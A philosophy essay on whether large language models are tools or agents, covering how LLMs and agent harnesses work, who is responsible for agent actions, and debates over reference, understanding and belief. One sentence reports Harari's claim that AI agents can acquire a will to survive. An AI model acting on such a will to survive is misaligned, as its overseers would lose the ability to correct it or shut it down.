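# Large language models between tool and agent: authorship, authenticity and responsibility

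## What do "tool" and "agent" mean, and how does a language model work?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it first to predict text, then to answer questions, reason and follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known products built on LLMs. People use them much as they use other software, to draft letters, look things up or repair code. But the models also hold conversations and draw up plans, and with extra software they can work through long tasks without anyone watching each step. This has led to a partly philosophical, partly practical argument over whether such a system is a tool or an agent, something that acts in its own right. The answer affects who counts as the author of what a model produces and who is responsible for the harm it causes.

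The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on the American television programme *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", the first technology able to make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Anoush Margaryan, a professor of digitalisation at Copenhagen Business School, quotes and rejects this remark in *AI is not an agent* (2025), arguing that AI is an advanced tool and should stay firmly under human control. Harari repeated his claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said that you decide whether to use a knife to cut salad or murder someone, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

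### Several meanings of "agent"

Much of the disagreement between Harari and Margaryan comes from their different definitions of "agent". Harari means something that can learn, change and make decisions without a person directing it. It needs no inner life, and he told the same audience that AIs have no mind and that there is "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything". He is not entirely consistent, since he also said that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, and later tied being an agent to being able to think. Margaryan's definition is much more demanding. She says an agent must act with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, which roughly mean looking ahead, acting on purpose, correcting one's own course and examining one's own motives. She states that machines cannot currently do this, but does not argue the point at length.

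So if a chess program finds moves its programmers never thought of, Harari could call it an agent and Margaryan could call it a tool without either being wrong about the program. But they do disagree about where the danger lies. Harari fears that something that makes its own decisions may take power from its owners, while Margaryan thinks talk of machine agency hides the people who design and control the machines.

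Philosophers' use of the word "agent" varies just as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that, in the broadest sense, anything that brings about a change is an agent, including a fire that burns a log. The usual sense is much narrower and covers beings that can act intentionally, typically for reasons, as when someone goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Between these two senses, some philosophers attribute "minimal agency" to bacteria, which regulate their interactions with their surroundings to stay alive but have no mental representation of a goal. In both narrower senses, an agent is something that acts and does not merely have effects. A tool is a thing whose purposes come from its makers and users, to whom people attribute its effects.

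Philosophers distinguish actions from mere events. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Both do damage, but only the deceiver acts. The most common theory holds that a movement is an action if the person's own desires, beliefs or intentions cause it. An example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, shows that this is not quite enough. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His motive caused the movement, yet he did not drop the man intentionally. Many philosophers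 conclude that the mental state has to guide the movement as well as cause it. Even when a machine behaves appropriately, we can therefore conclude little about whether it is acting until we also look at what produces the behaviour.

### What makes a state about something

A desire can be about a haircut, and a belief can be about a barber. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. The word is confusing because it covers beliefs, fears and memories as well as intentions. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that a belief can be about icebergs, although an iceberg is not about anything. A book can also be about icebergs, but its intentionality seems to be derived, which means that it depends on how others interpret the book. Ink marks on a page, for example, are about Napoleon because people who know of Napoleon use them as a sentence.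 Intentionality is intrinsic, or original, if it belongs to the system itself and needs no interpreter.

Keshet illustrates the difference with a thought and a thermometer reading. Someone sees a dog in a yard and thinks, "There is a dog in the yard." The thought means something to that person, who is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, the temperature, but it means nothing to the thermometer. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. The number is a statement about the room only because of the people who built the thermometer and read it.

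Dennett and Haugeland add a case in which the borrowed meaning changes while the machine stays the same. A vending machine built in the United States enters a certain internal state whenever it accepts a quarter. If the machine is moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboa for years had the same weight and size as the quarter, the same state signals a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a counterfeit. The machine's internal workings therefore don't determine which coin the state is about.

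In 1987, Dennett and Haugeland imagined an encyclopedia loaded into a computer that answers typed questions. Naive users might think they were communicating with someone. Dennett and Haugeland question the usual verdict that such a system is "still just a tool", with no goals except those its users give it. They remark that the reasoning behind this verdict "is not really an argument", and find it more promising to deny that human thoughts have any special original meaning either. Interpretationists, who credit a system with beliefs if and only if doing so explains its behaviour well, hold a similar view. The distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality is therefore useful for stating the dispute about LLMs, but not all sides accept it.

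### How a language model produces text

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, explain how GPT-3 works, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for its successors. If the input is "Elephants don't play", the software first cuts it into tokens, chunks of a few letters each: "Ele", "phants", "don", "'t" and "play". GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It replaces each token with a list of 12,288 numbers, a position on a kind of map where words with similar uses lie near one another, and adds a numerical mark for the token's place in the sentence. The lists then pass through 96 blocks of arithmetic. In each block, a step called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that "play" has different numbers after "elephants" than after "musicians", and a further network transforms the result.

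What comes out at the end is a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over all the candidates, and *T* is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. As an invented example, suppose there are only three candidates: "chess" with a score of 3, "cards" with 2 and "purple" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. The probability of "chess" rises to about 88 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 55 percent at a temperature of 2.

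The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Barandiaran and Almendros liken it to spinning a roulette wheel with slots of unequal size. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. Engineers can also set the program to always pick the most likely token, or to draw only from a shortlist of likely ones. The program adds the new token to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a marker that means "stop".

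Training sets the numbers that the model uses to make its predictions, 175 billion of them in GPT-3. They start out random, so the model might continue "Elephants don't play" with "purple". The training software measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the word that actually came next in some human text, then shifts every number a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which Barandiaran and Almendros equate to about two million books.

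That produces a good predictor of text but not yet a helpful assistant, because a question can plausibly be followed by another question. Engineers then train the model on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, such as a long article and its summary. Next, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they liked more likely.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. The model generates many attempts at a problem, for example in mathematics, with the reasoning written out. A checking procedure or a second model scores the attempts, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to a cook who tries out recipes and gets marks from a critic. Keshet writes that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the first stage, where the model learns from human text, but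 not of this one, which trains the model on sampled attempts. The objective also changes, because the model is now rewarded for reaching the answer, whether or not a human would have put it that way.

Once training ends, the model's numbers stay fixed. On its own, the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

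### From language model to AI agent

Engineers get around this by connecting the LLM to memory, to other programs and to a loop that lets it carry out a task in many steps. They call the result an "AI agent". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook from Leiden University, defines agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. The definition does not mention beliefs or intentions, so showing that a system meets it leaves the philosophical question open. The textbook also describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code around the model that assembles its input and passes on its output.

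Barandiaran and Almendros list five additions. Memory can be as simple as a file of notes and summaries that the harness feeds back to the model later. For planning, the harness or the user prompts the model to break the task into parts before it starts. For self-checking, the model gets its own output back with a request to find the mistakes, which improves results a great deal. Software tools are programs the model can operate by producing commands in a set format, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service. (Here "tool" has its everyday engineering sense, and using tools doesn't settle whether an agent is itself a tool.) Finally, several agents can work together, with one producing a result and another criticising it. Newer "reasoning" models have much of the planning and self-checking trained into them.

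In an invented example, a user types, "Book me a train to Vienna on the 12th and two nights near the conference hall, for at most 500 euros." The harness assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, a description of each available program, the user's request and a saved note that this person dislikes early departures. The model outputs a plan, then a command to search for trains. The harness runs the search, adds the timetable to the text and calls the model again. A train that doesn't leave early costs 140 euros, and the first hotel costs 210 a night. When the harness prompts the model to check the total, the model outputs that 560 euros is too much and calls for another search. This search finds a room at 170 a night, which brings the trip to 480. A second agent, instructed to check the booking terms, reports that the rate is non-refundable. Before paying, the harness asks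 the user to confirm. Once the user clicks "yes", the harness sends the payment and saves a note of the booking to memory.

Nobody told the system to pick that hotel, but someone did decide that it should pause before payment. The pause came from a few lines of code that the deployer, the company that put the agent into service, could have left out. The developer, who built the model, may have had no say in it.

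Errors accumulate over long chains of steps. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time and nothing catches the errors, a task of fifty steps succeeds only about 36 percent of the time. Barandiaran and Almendros worried about this kind of accumulation, and in their 2025 revision they still found AI agents far behind people on tests of multi-step tasks. Systems have since improved. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a model, lists tasks such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, doing research online, and installing and testing software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the model scored 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

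A system that works unattended for forty minutes is hard to think of as a tool like a hammer, and evaluators have adapted their measures to such work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Companies also now have agents work with groups of people. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a move from one person with one agent to shared workspaces, with "teams of humans setting the strategy, and Claude executing the work". Margaryan objects to the language of teamwork because it puts people and machines on the same level, but this division of labour is close to her own, in which humans set the ends.

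### Why the label matters

If a person flips a switch, which turns on a light and alerts a burglar, the person has done all three things, even though they didn't plan to alert the burglar. Philosophers call this the accordion effect, because what someone did stretches to include its consequences. This includes consequences brought about with a tool, so the person gets all the credit for lighting the room and the switch gets none.

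In *An Agent or a Tool?*, Holtgrave takes the same view of more elaborate devices, using the example of a painter with a robot that carries out orders. At first the results surprise the painter, but with practice the painter learns what the robot will do in response to each command. From then on, the picture is the painter's work and a flaw in it is the painter's mistake, whatever gallery visitors say about the machine.

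Another agent's action normally stops the accordion. If the burglar panics and knocks down a neighbour on the way out, the burglar is responsible for that, not the person who turned on the light. The rule has exceptions, since employers answer for their staff and people who incite a crime share the blame for it, but it explains why the choice between "tool" and "agent" matters. If the booking system reserves a room for the wrong week, calling it a tool makes the error some person's, while calling it an agent in the full sense puts at least part of the blame on the system. Harari also asks governments whether they will recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and to sue. Keshet wants responsibility to stay with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

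However, that list has four entries, while the painter was alone with the robot. In the Vienna case, the user never saw the hotels that the search discarded, the deployer wrote the rule about payment but nothing about dates, and the developer did not know about the trip. Even if the system is only a tool, someone still has to determine whose tool it is.

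## Can a language model's output be explained as the work of a tool?

Anyone who calls an LLM a tool needs to explain why its output reads like the work of a mind. The best-known explanation comes from Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and philosopher at Berkeley. She holds that LLMs are cultural technologies, which, like writing, print, libraries and internet search, give people access to what others have found out. In her view, the intelligence behind a model's answer belongs to the people who wrote the training texts. If she is right, those who might deserve credit for the output include these writers as well as the developer, the deployer and the user.

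### Language models as cultural technologies

Gopnik bases her case partly on a comparison between models and children. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission versus truth, imitation versus innovation*, called the models "imitation engines" and tested whether they could discover new tools and new causal structures as children do. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell says that children are better at discovering new causal relationships and attributes the difference to contact with the world. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), Gopnik describes her small son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He banged the avocado, picked it up and turned it over, and ate very little of it, but he learned something from each attempt. An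 LLM, by contrast, learns mostly from text that people wrote after making their own attempts.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, added a comparison with markets and bureaucracies. A price sums up an enormous amount of information about production, so a buyer can act on it without knowing the details. An LLM similarly condenses a vast body of writing into statistical patterns, losing much in the process, and lets people rearrange what remains, for example by turning ornate prose into plain prose. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants. Farrell and colleagues give little weight to the machine's resemblance to a person. They see chatbots as successors to Hercules, Peter Rabbit and the other invented characters through which people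 have always passed on information.

They argue that LLMs lack the abilities of an intelligent agent, which can perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise its own models of that world, and set itself new goals. If nobody had these abilities, culture would have nothing to pass on: "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." They allow that a future system might have these abilities, and they don't claim that LLMs produce nothing new. They expect the models to be least accurate in situations that are rare or absent in the training data, but think the models may help people find connections that nobody has noticed.

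Researchers can check part of this picture. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) write in *AI as Social Technology* that someone with access to a model and its training texts can trace an output back to individual sources and their authors. But unlike a library, which contains only sentences that somebody wrote, LLMs constantly produce sentences that nobody has written. These seem to mean something too, and the comparison with libraries doesn't explain where that meaning comes from.

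### How a new sentence can borrow its meaning

The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald offer an explanation in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), although they end up doubting the view it supports. They call their version of this view bibliotechnism, from the Greek words for "book" and "skill". It holds that LLMs are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

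When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. Lederman and Mahowald call this basic meaning and stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce it. The same word in the 423rd copy of the third printing has derivative meaning. It refers to Shakespeare because a chain of causes connects it to what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise that chain, so if a loose page flies into a faulty photocopier and gets copied by accident, the word on the copies still refers to Shakespeare. Derivative meaning is therefore not quite the same as the derived intentionality of a thermometer reading, which depends on the people who interpret it. A photocopy has derivative meaning even if nobody reads it, because of where its words came from.

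If bibliotechnism is true, everything an LLM produces must have derivative meaning or none at all. To find out whether new text could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald begin with the simplest possible language model, which ignores context and repeatedly copies a single word picked at random from the training texts. Whenever it copies "Shakespeare", the copy refers to the poet, just as a photocopy would. But nearly all its strings of words are gibberish, and it could produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" only by chance. Lederman and Mahowald judge that each word would then have a meaning, but the sentence would have no more meaning than sand that the wind had blown into the shape of a sentence, because the model copied the words without the "glue" that binds them together.

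At the other extreme, a model that chooses each word by looking at the previous 999 will reproduce long passages of its training texts. Its sentences have meaning, but they aren't new.

Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that takes a sentence, finds the names in it and replaces each with a name drawn at random from the training texts. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it is meaningful. "Plato" gets its reference from one text, and the rest of the sentence comes from another. The two parts form a meaningful sentence because the program reliably preserves the grammatical structure of its input.

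This suggests a test for other models. Take some property P of the texts that go in:

- If the texts have P, does the output reliably have P?
- If the texts lacked P, would the output reliably lack P?

If the answer to both questions is yes, there is good reason to think that the model passes P on from old text to new. (Lederman and Mahowald call this test rough, since two yeses are neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient.) For P they choose intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the string in line with the conventions of English. They don't choose grammaticality, because a sentence such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" can be grammatical and still mean nothing.

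LLMs seem to pass this test, since they overwhelmingly produce intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Factual errors don't count against them, because a sentence like "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is still intelligible. A model that uses only the previous word to choose the next one does worse. It may print "Shakespeare wrote plays", but it connects "Shakespeare" with "plays" only because each often appears next to "wrote". Lederman and Mahowald doubt that such a model's longer sentences mean anything.

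*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that LLMs don't really copy words at all. It is responding to the philosopher Steffen Koch, who thinks that names in LLM output refer in the same way as names people pick up from one another. The paper argues that training uses internet posts only as data about which sequences of words are probable, just as someone can count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy while ignoring what Kant meant. But the comparison is unfair, because a count of "and" would come out much the same whatever Kant had believed, whereas a model that continues "Shakespeare was born in" with "1564" does so because of what people wrote about Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald add that the low-level mechanism doesn't matter. A photocopier responds only to marks on paper, but its copies have meaning because it reliably turns words into words.

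Changes in training are a bigger worry. In an earlier draft of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald assume that people wrote all the training text and set aside the machine-made text that it probably contains. Since then, developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning from a model's own output. A copy of a copy can still refer to Shakespeare, so learning from that output needn't break the link to human writing. But training that rewards only the right answer doesn't directly reward reasoning that people can understand, which weakens the claim that the output inherits its intelligibility from human writing.

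### A name with no original

Lederman and Mahowald then raise an objection that their account, as it stands, cannot meet. They asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts under that name, so that the user could try to guess who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy and played a critical role in the Revolution. Starlight became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take Starlight to be Robespierre.

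In the sentence "Marion Starlight was arrested and executed," the words "arrested" and "executed" can get their meaning from their countless uses in the training texts. The sentence is also intelligible, and the model passes on intelligibility. "Marion" and "Starlight" both occur in the training texts too, but presumably nobody there uses them together to refer to Robespierre, so no chain leads from the name back to an original use. Yet the sentence seems true, and it can be true only if the name refers to someone who was arrested and executed. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

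They assumed that the name was new and did not check. In the earlier draft, they suggest that researchers could check this by using a model trained on a known collection of texts. The assumption matters little, since an odder name would work just as well.

A better objection to the example compares the LLM to a simple program that replaces every "Robespierre" in a book with "Xqz". Arguably "Xqz" then refers to Robespierre by way of the name it replaced, and "Marion Starlight" might do the same. Lederman and Mahowald's other example rules this out. They propose asking an LLM to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name the parts and describe the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a lopsided house, names the chimney "Tolliver" and writes that Tolliver leans to the left. The chimney did not exist until the model drew it, so no training text can have referred to it under any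 name, and "Tolliver" isn't a substitute for an older word. Lederman and Mahowald don't report running this task, but current models can certainly do it.

According to the standard theory, people who introduce a name intend to use it for a particular thing. If the model intended "Tolliver" to refer to the chimney, that intention settles what the name refers to. Interpretationists can accept that the model had this intention, since it would explain the model's behaviour well. Bibliotechnists can't, so they must find a human intention that gives the name its reference or deny that the name refers to anything.

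### Whose intention could fix the name?

The user is an obvious source of the name's reference, since whoever sets up the guessing game presumably intends the name, whatever it turns out to be, to refer to the person the text describes. Lederman and Mahowald reply with a case in which no user intends anything. A machine feeds random strings of words to an LLM, and one of them happens to match the guessing-game prompt. The model answers as before, and they think "Marion Starlight" still refers to Robespierre. But by their own account, a random string that looks like a request has no more meaning than the sentence in the sand, so a bibliotechnist could still insist that the name in the answer is just as empty.

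However, AI agents raise the same difficulty even when luck plays no part. Suppose the agent that booked the trip to Vienna had saved two hotels in its notes as "plan A" and "plan B", and later paid for plan B. The user never saw these labels. Even if the user intended, in a very general way, that any labels should stand for whatever they needed to stand for, that wouldn't explain why "plan B" refers to one hotel rather than the other.

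Readers might supply the reference instead, and Lederman and Mahowald consider this the bibliotechnist's most promising reply. In its simplest form, a text means whatever readers would take it to mean, so the sentence that the wind made in the sand has as much meaning as an identical one written by a Shakespeare enthusiast. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have a more careful version, in which the correct interpretation is the one that gives the reader the most knowledge. Nobody can learn about Shakespeare from the wind, so this version doesn't count the marks in the sand as a sentence about him. In response, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a frog that evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the English word "rain". Listeners could learn about the next day's weather from it, yet the frog would not be using an English word. They don't claim that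 the theory is beyond repair, only that nobody has yet shown how it could exclude the frog's croak and still count an LLM's output as meaningful.

The guessing game raises another problem. Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety, and he went to the guillotine with Robespierre. It should be possible for a player who guesses Saint-Just to be wrong, but if each reader's interpretation settled whom the name refers to, every guess would be right. Cappelen and Dever can avoid this result where the text fits one man better than the other, but where it fits both, their theory may leave no right answer. That might be correct, since the model may never have settled on one person. But if the tool view relies on readers, it also moves part of the credit for what a text says from the tool's makers and users to anyone who reads it.

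An LLM's output might get its meaning from the designers' intentions, as a thermometer's readings do. A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the number still refers to that temperature because the maker intended all its readings to work that way. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that this explanation covers LLMs. Two teams could build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot. If the designers' purpose fixes the meaning, the name "Marion Starlight" refers to someone only in the chatbot's output, even if both models print the same text. Lederman and Mahowald raise a similar objection to Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who trace the meaning of LLM output to the stage of training in which people rate the answers. Models that haven't gone through this stage also produce text that seems meaningful.

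*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* nevertheless defends the designers. In its main example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends an automatic message to "Samuel". The name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The general purposes that the bank shares with its customers are enough to determine which one. The article accepts that origins matter. If an exact duplicate of an LLM came into existence by accident, without designers or training texts, nothing it printed would be true. Someone who accepts that can presumably also accept that the two teams' models differ.

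But the bank example doesn't help much with invented names. The father meant himself by "Samuel" when he filled in a form, so a person connected the name with the customer, and the bank's computer only kept the connection. The maker of a thermometer also decides in advance which number goes with which temperature, whereas nobody decided in advance that "Tolliver" would go with the chimney. The designers may well have wanted the model to use names properly, but the model's own processing, not this general wish, singles out the chimney. One can still call the model a tool, but it is then doing something that normally requires a person's intention.

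Bibliotechnists can also accept that names invented by an LLM have no meaning, while most LLM text has borrowed meaning. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for this position. It implies that "Tolliver leans to the left" isn't true, although anyone can see in the picture that the chimney leans. This problem may be smaller than it seems, because as soon as a user types "make Tolliver taller", a person has used the name for the chimney, and later uses can borrow their meaning from that one. Only names that no person ever takes up would stay meaningless, like "plan B" in the booking agent's notes. There will be more of these as agents do more of their work unattended.

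Some people who regard LLMs as cultural technologies would say that reference is the wrong concern. Leif Weatherby, as Farrell describes his view, treats language as a system whose most important properties depend on neither the world it describes nor the intentions of the people who use it. An LLM could then produce culture without referring to anything. This view avoids the problem of reference, but it gives up much of what Gopnik values in culture, which is that it carries information about the world.

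Lederman and Mahowald conclude that novel reference is some evidence that LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions, in a thin sense that doesn't require consciousness. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard one finds it to accept the alternatives, and denying that the names refer is not absurd. Their claim that meaning borrowed from the training texts cannot account for everything LLMs appear to say is better supported.

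### New ideas and the mathematics of 2026

Bibliotechnism also holds that cultural technologies transmit what already existed and, as Lederman and Mahowald write, are "not themselves responsible for new ideas or information". In the October 2025 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that reasoning models could now prove some mathematical theorems. Gopnik answered that texts on the web contain patterns of reasoning as well as facts, and that the models reproduce the steps people took in solving other problems. She said that a legal code holds more law than any one lawyer knows, but nobody thinks of the code as a lawyer. She would be impressed if the models designed experiments that revealed something about the world that the people around them didn't know. Cowen replied that they were already doing this in biology.

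Taken literally, the claim that LLMs only transmit existing information is now false. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a new proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. It is hard to dismiss this as a famous problem that happened to be easy for AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

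The proof uses many published results, which Rubinstein (2026) catalogues in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and a defender of the library comparison might say that it only recombines them. But human mathematicians also build on published results, and nobody concludes that they merely transmit them. Saying that the theorem was already implicit in the axioms of mathematics doesn't help the comparison either, since that is true of every theorem.

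Gopnik's account of how reasoning models work also leaves out reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed and so can strengthen a line of reasoning that appears nowhere on the web.

Narrower versions of the claim are easier to defend. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay from earlier in 2026, grants that AI models are creative in some respects but finds that they have not yet developed "conceptually new theories or structures", though it expects that they will, probably sooner rather than later. Mathematicians may need some time to decide whether the Riemann proof already contains such a structure, because its first version was about 17 million lines of computer code. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only its residue. He may be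 right about the purpose of mathematics, but he concedes that machines now produce the theorems.

Mathematics also doesn't answer Gopnik's demand for experiments, because a computer can check a proof line by line without any physical experiment. If LLMs are limited by a lack of contact with the world, we would expect to notice it least in mathematics.

Even a machine that produces new knowledge can be a tool. When a pocket calculator multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, the answer is new information, but nobody thinks the calculator is an agent. So the Riemann proof counts against the comparison with a library more than against the tool view as a whole. But a calculator follows a method people devised for that kind of problem, whereas nobody had a method for proving the Riemann hypothesis.

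## Does a language model understand, believe or want anything?

Lederman and Mahowald treated the names that LLMs invent as some evidence that the models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Several older arguments are meant to show that no program, or at least none that learns only from text, can understand the words it processes. If any of them is sound, that evidence is worthless. Most participants in this debate leave open the separate question of whether a model is conscious, in the sense of feeling anything.

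### Three arguments that symbols are not enough

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters that the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, although he has no idea what any of it means. The argument he drew from this, known as the Chinese Room, goes roughly as follows:

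1. A program handles symbols only according to their shape (their syntax).
2. Understanding requires a grasp of what symbols mean (their semantics).
3. Handling symbols according to their shape is not enough to give anyone a grasp of their meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding.

The story supports the third premise. The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. But perhaps a process in his head would then understand Chinese even though he didn't. That sounds strange, but so does memorising the rulebook, which for GPT-3 would mean memorising 175 billion numbers. Brain cells respond to chemicals and electrical signals, not to meanings, yet people understand things. Searle may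 be right that brains have causal powers that no program has just by being a program, but the story of the room doesn't establish this.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a related difficulty in 1990, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as your first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition would lead you to more characters, and you would never get out. Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system itself, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Applied to LLMs, his reasoning gives this argument:

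1. If a system's symbols connect only to other symbols, they have meaning only for an outside interpreter.
2. To mean something to the system itself, some symbols must connect directly to the world, as when someone can pick out a horse by looking.
3. An LLM that handles only text has no such connection.
4. Therefore, its words mean nothing to it.

Harnad's argument leaves more room for machines than Searle's does, since a robot with cameras might pass where a text program fails.

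The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) aimed their version at language models in particular:

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. Nothing can learn a relation from examples of only one of its two sides.
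4. Therefore, a model that learns only from form does not learn meaning.

They illustrate this with a hyper-intelligent octopus. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus listens in, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually takes one person's place. It copes well with small talk. Then the other person invents a catapult and wants to discuss it, but the octopus has never come across anything like it.

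*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a 2026 philosophy paper by Goldstein and Levinstein, replies that text does connect a model to the world, only less directly than eyes do. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's internal activity. An indirect connection is often enough for one thing to represent another. A drop in air pressure causes both a storm and a change in a barometer's reading, so the reading represents the coming storm even though neither causes the other. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether the octopus could represent a catapult, but they think it could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see.

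They also cite an experiment that bears on Bender and Koller's third premise. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network on which LLMs are built, on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The process is like a machine with three settings, each of which favours different letters, and the network receives only the letters. An ideal observer would keep a running estimate of which setting the machine was in. Shai and colleagues found such estimates in the network's internal activity, arranged in the geometry that theory predicts. The network had therefore learned about the hidden cause from its visible effects alone. This falls far short of understanding catapults, but it makes the third premise hard to accept as a general rule.

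The first premise depends on one's theory of meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review that is mostly sceptical about machine minds, points out that some theories locate a word's meaning in its relations to other words, which a model can learn from text. The second premise is out of date for many systems. Current models often process images as well as text, and a coding agent that runs a faulty program gets an error message from the computer rather than from a human writer. Goldstein and Levinstein call the grounding objection fragile because, even if it succeeds against a text-only model, it fails against a similar model with a camera. These replies don't show that any of these systems understands anything. To show that, we need an account of what mental states are.

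### Two theories of belief

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) divides theories of belief into shallow and deep ones. On a shallow theory, to believe that it will rain is to be disposed to behave in ways that would be appropriate if it were going to rain, given one's other beliefs and desires. Someone who hates getting wet takes an umbrella, and someone with washing on the line brings it in. What goes on inside the believer doesn't matter. This view is called interpretationism, and its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson stressed that beliefs come in large groups, because we can only make sense of someone's mistakes if we take them to be right about most things.

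Dennett's version is based on prediction. Suppose you are playing chess against a computer. You could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, but the calculation would be hopeless. You could use its design to predict that the move will be legal and probably good, but not which move it will be. Or you could assume that it wants to win and believes its bishop is in danger, and predict that it will protect the bishop. Dennett calls this third approach the intentional stance. He holds that if it predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, and no simpler approach would do as well, then the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This claim, which Frankish quotes, is stronger than Freire and colleagues' description of the intentional stance as a useful strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like.

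Dennett warns against attributing more to a system than we need to predict its behavior. A thermostat can't distinguish a room from a boiler, so we shouldn't say it believes that the room is too hot. At most, it believes that some unspecified thing has too much of some unspecified property.

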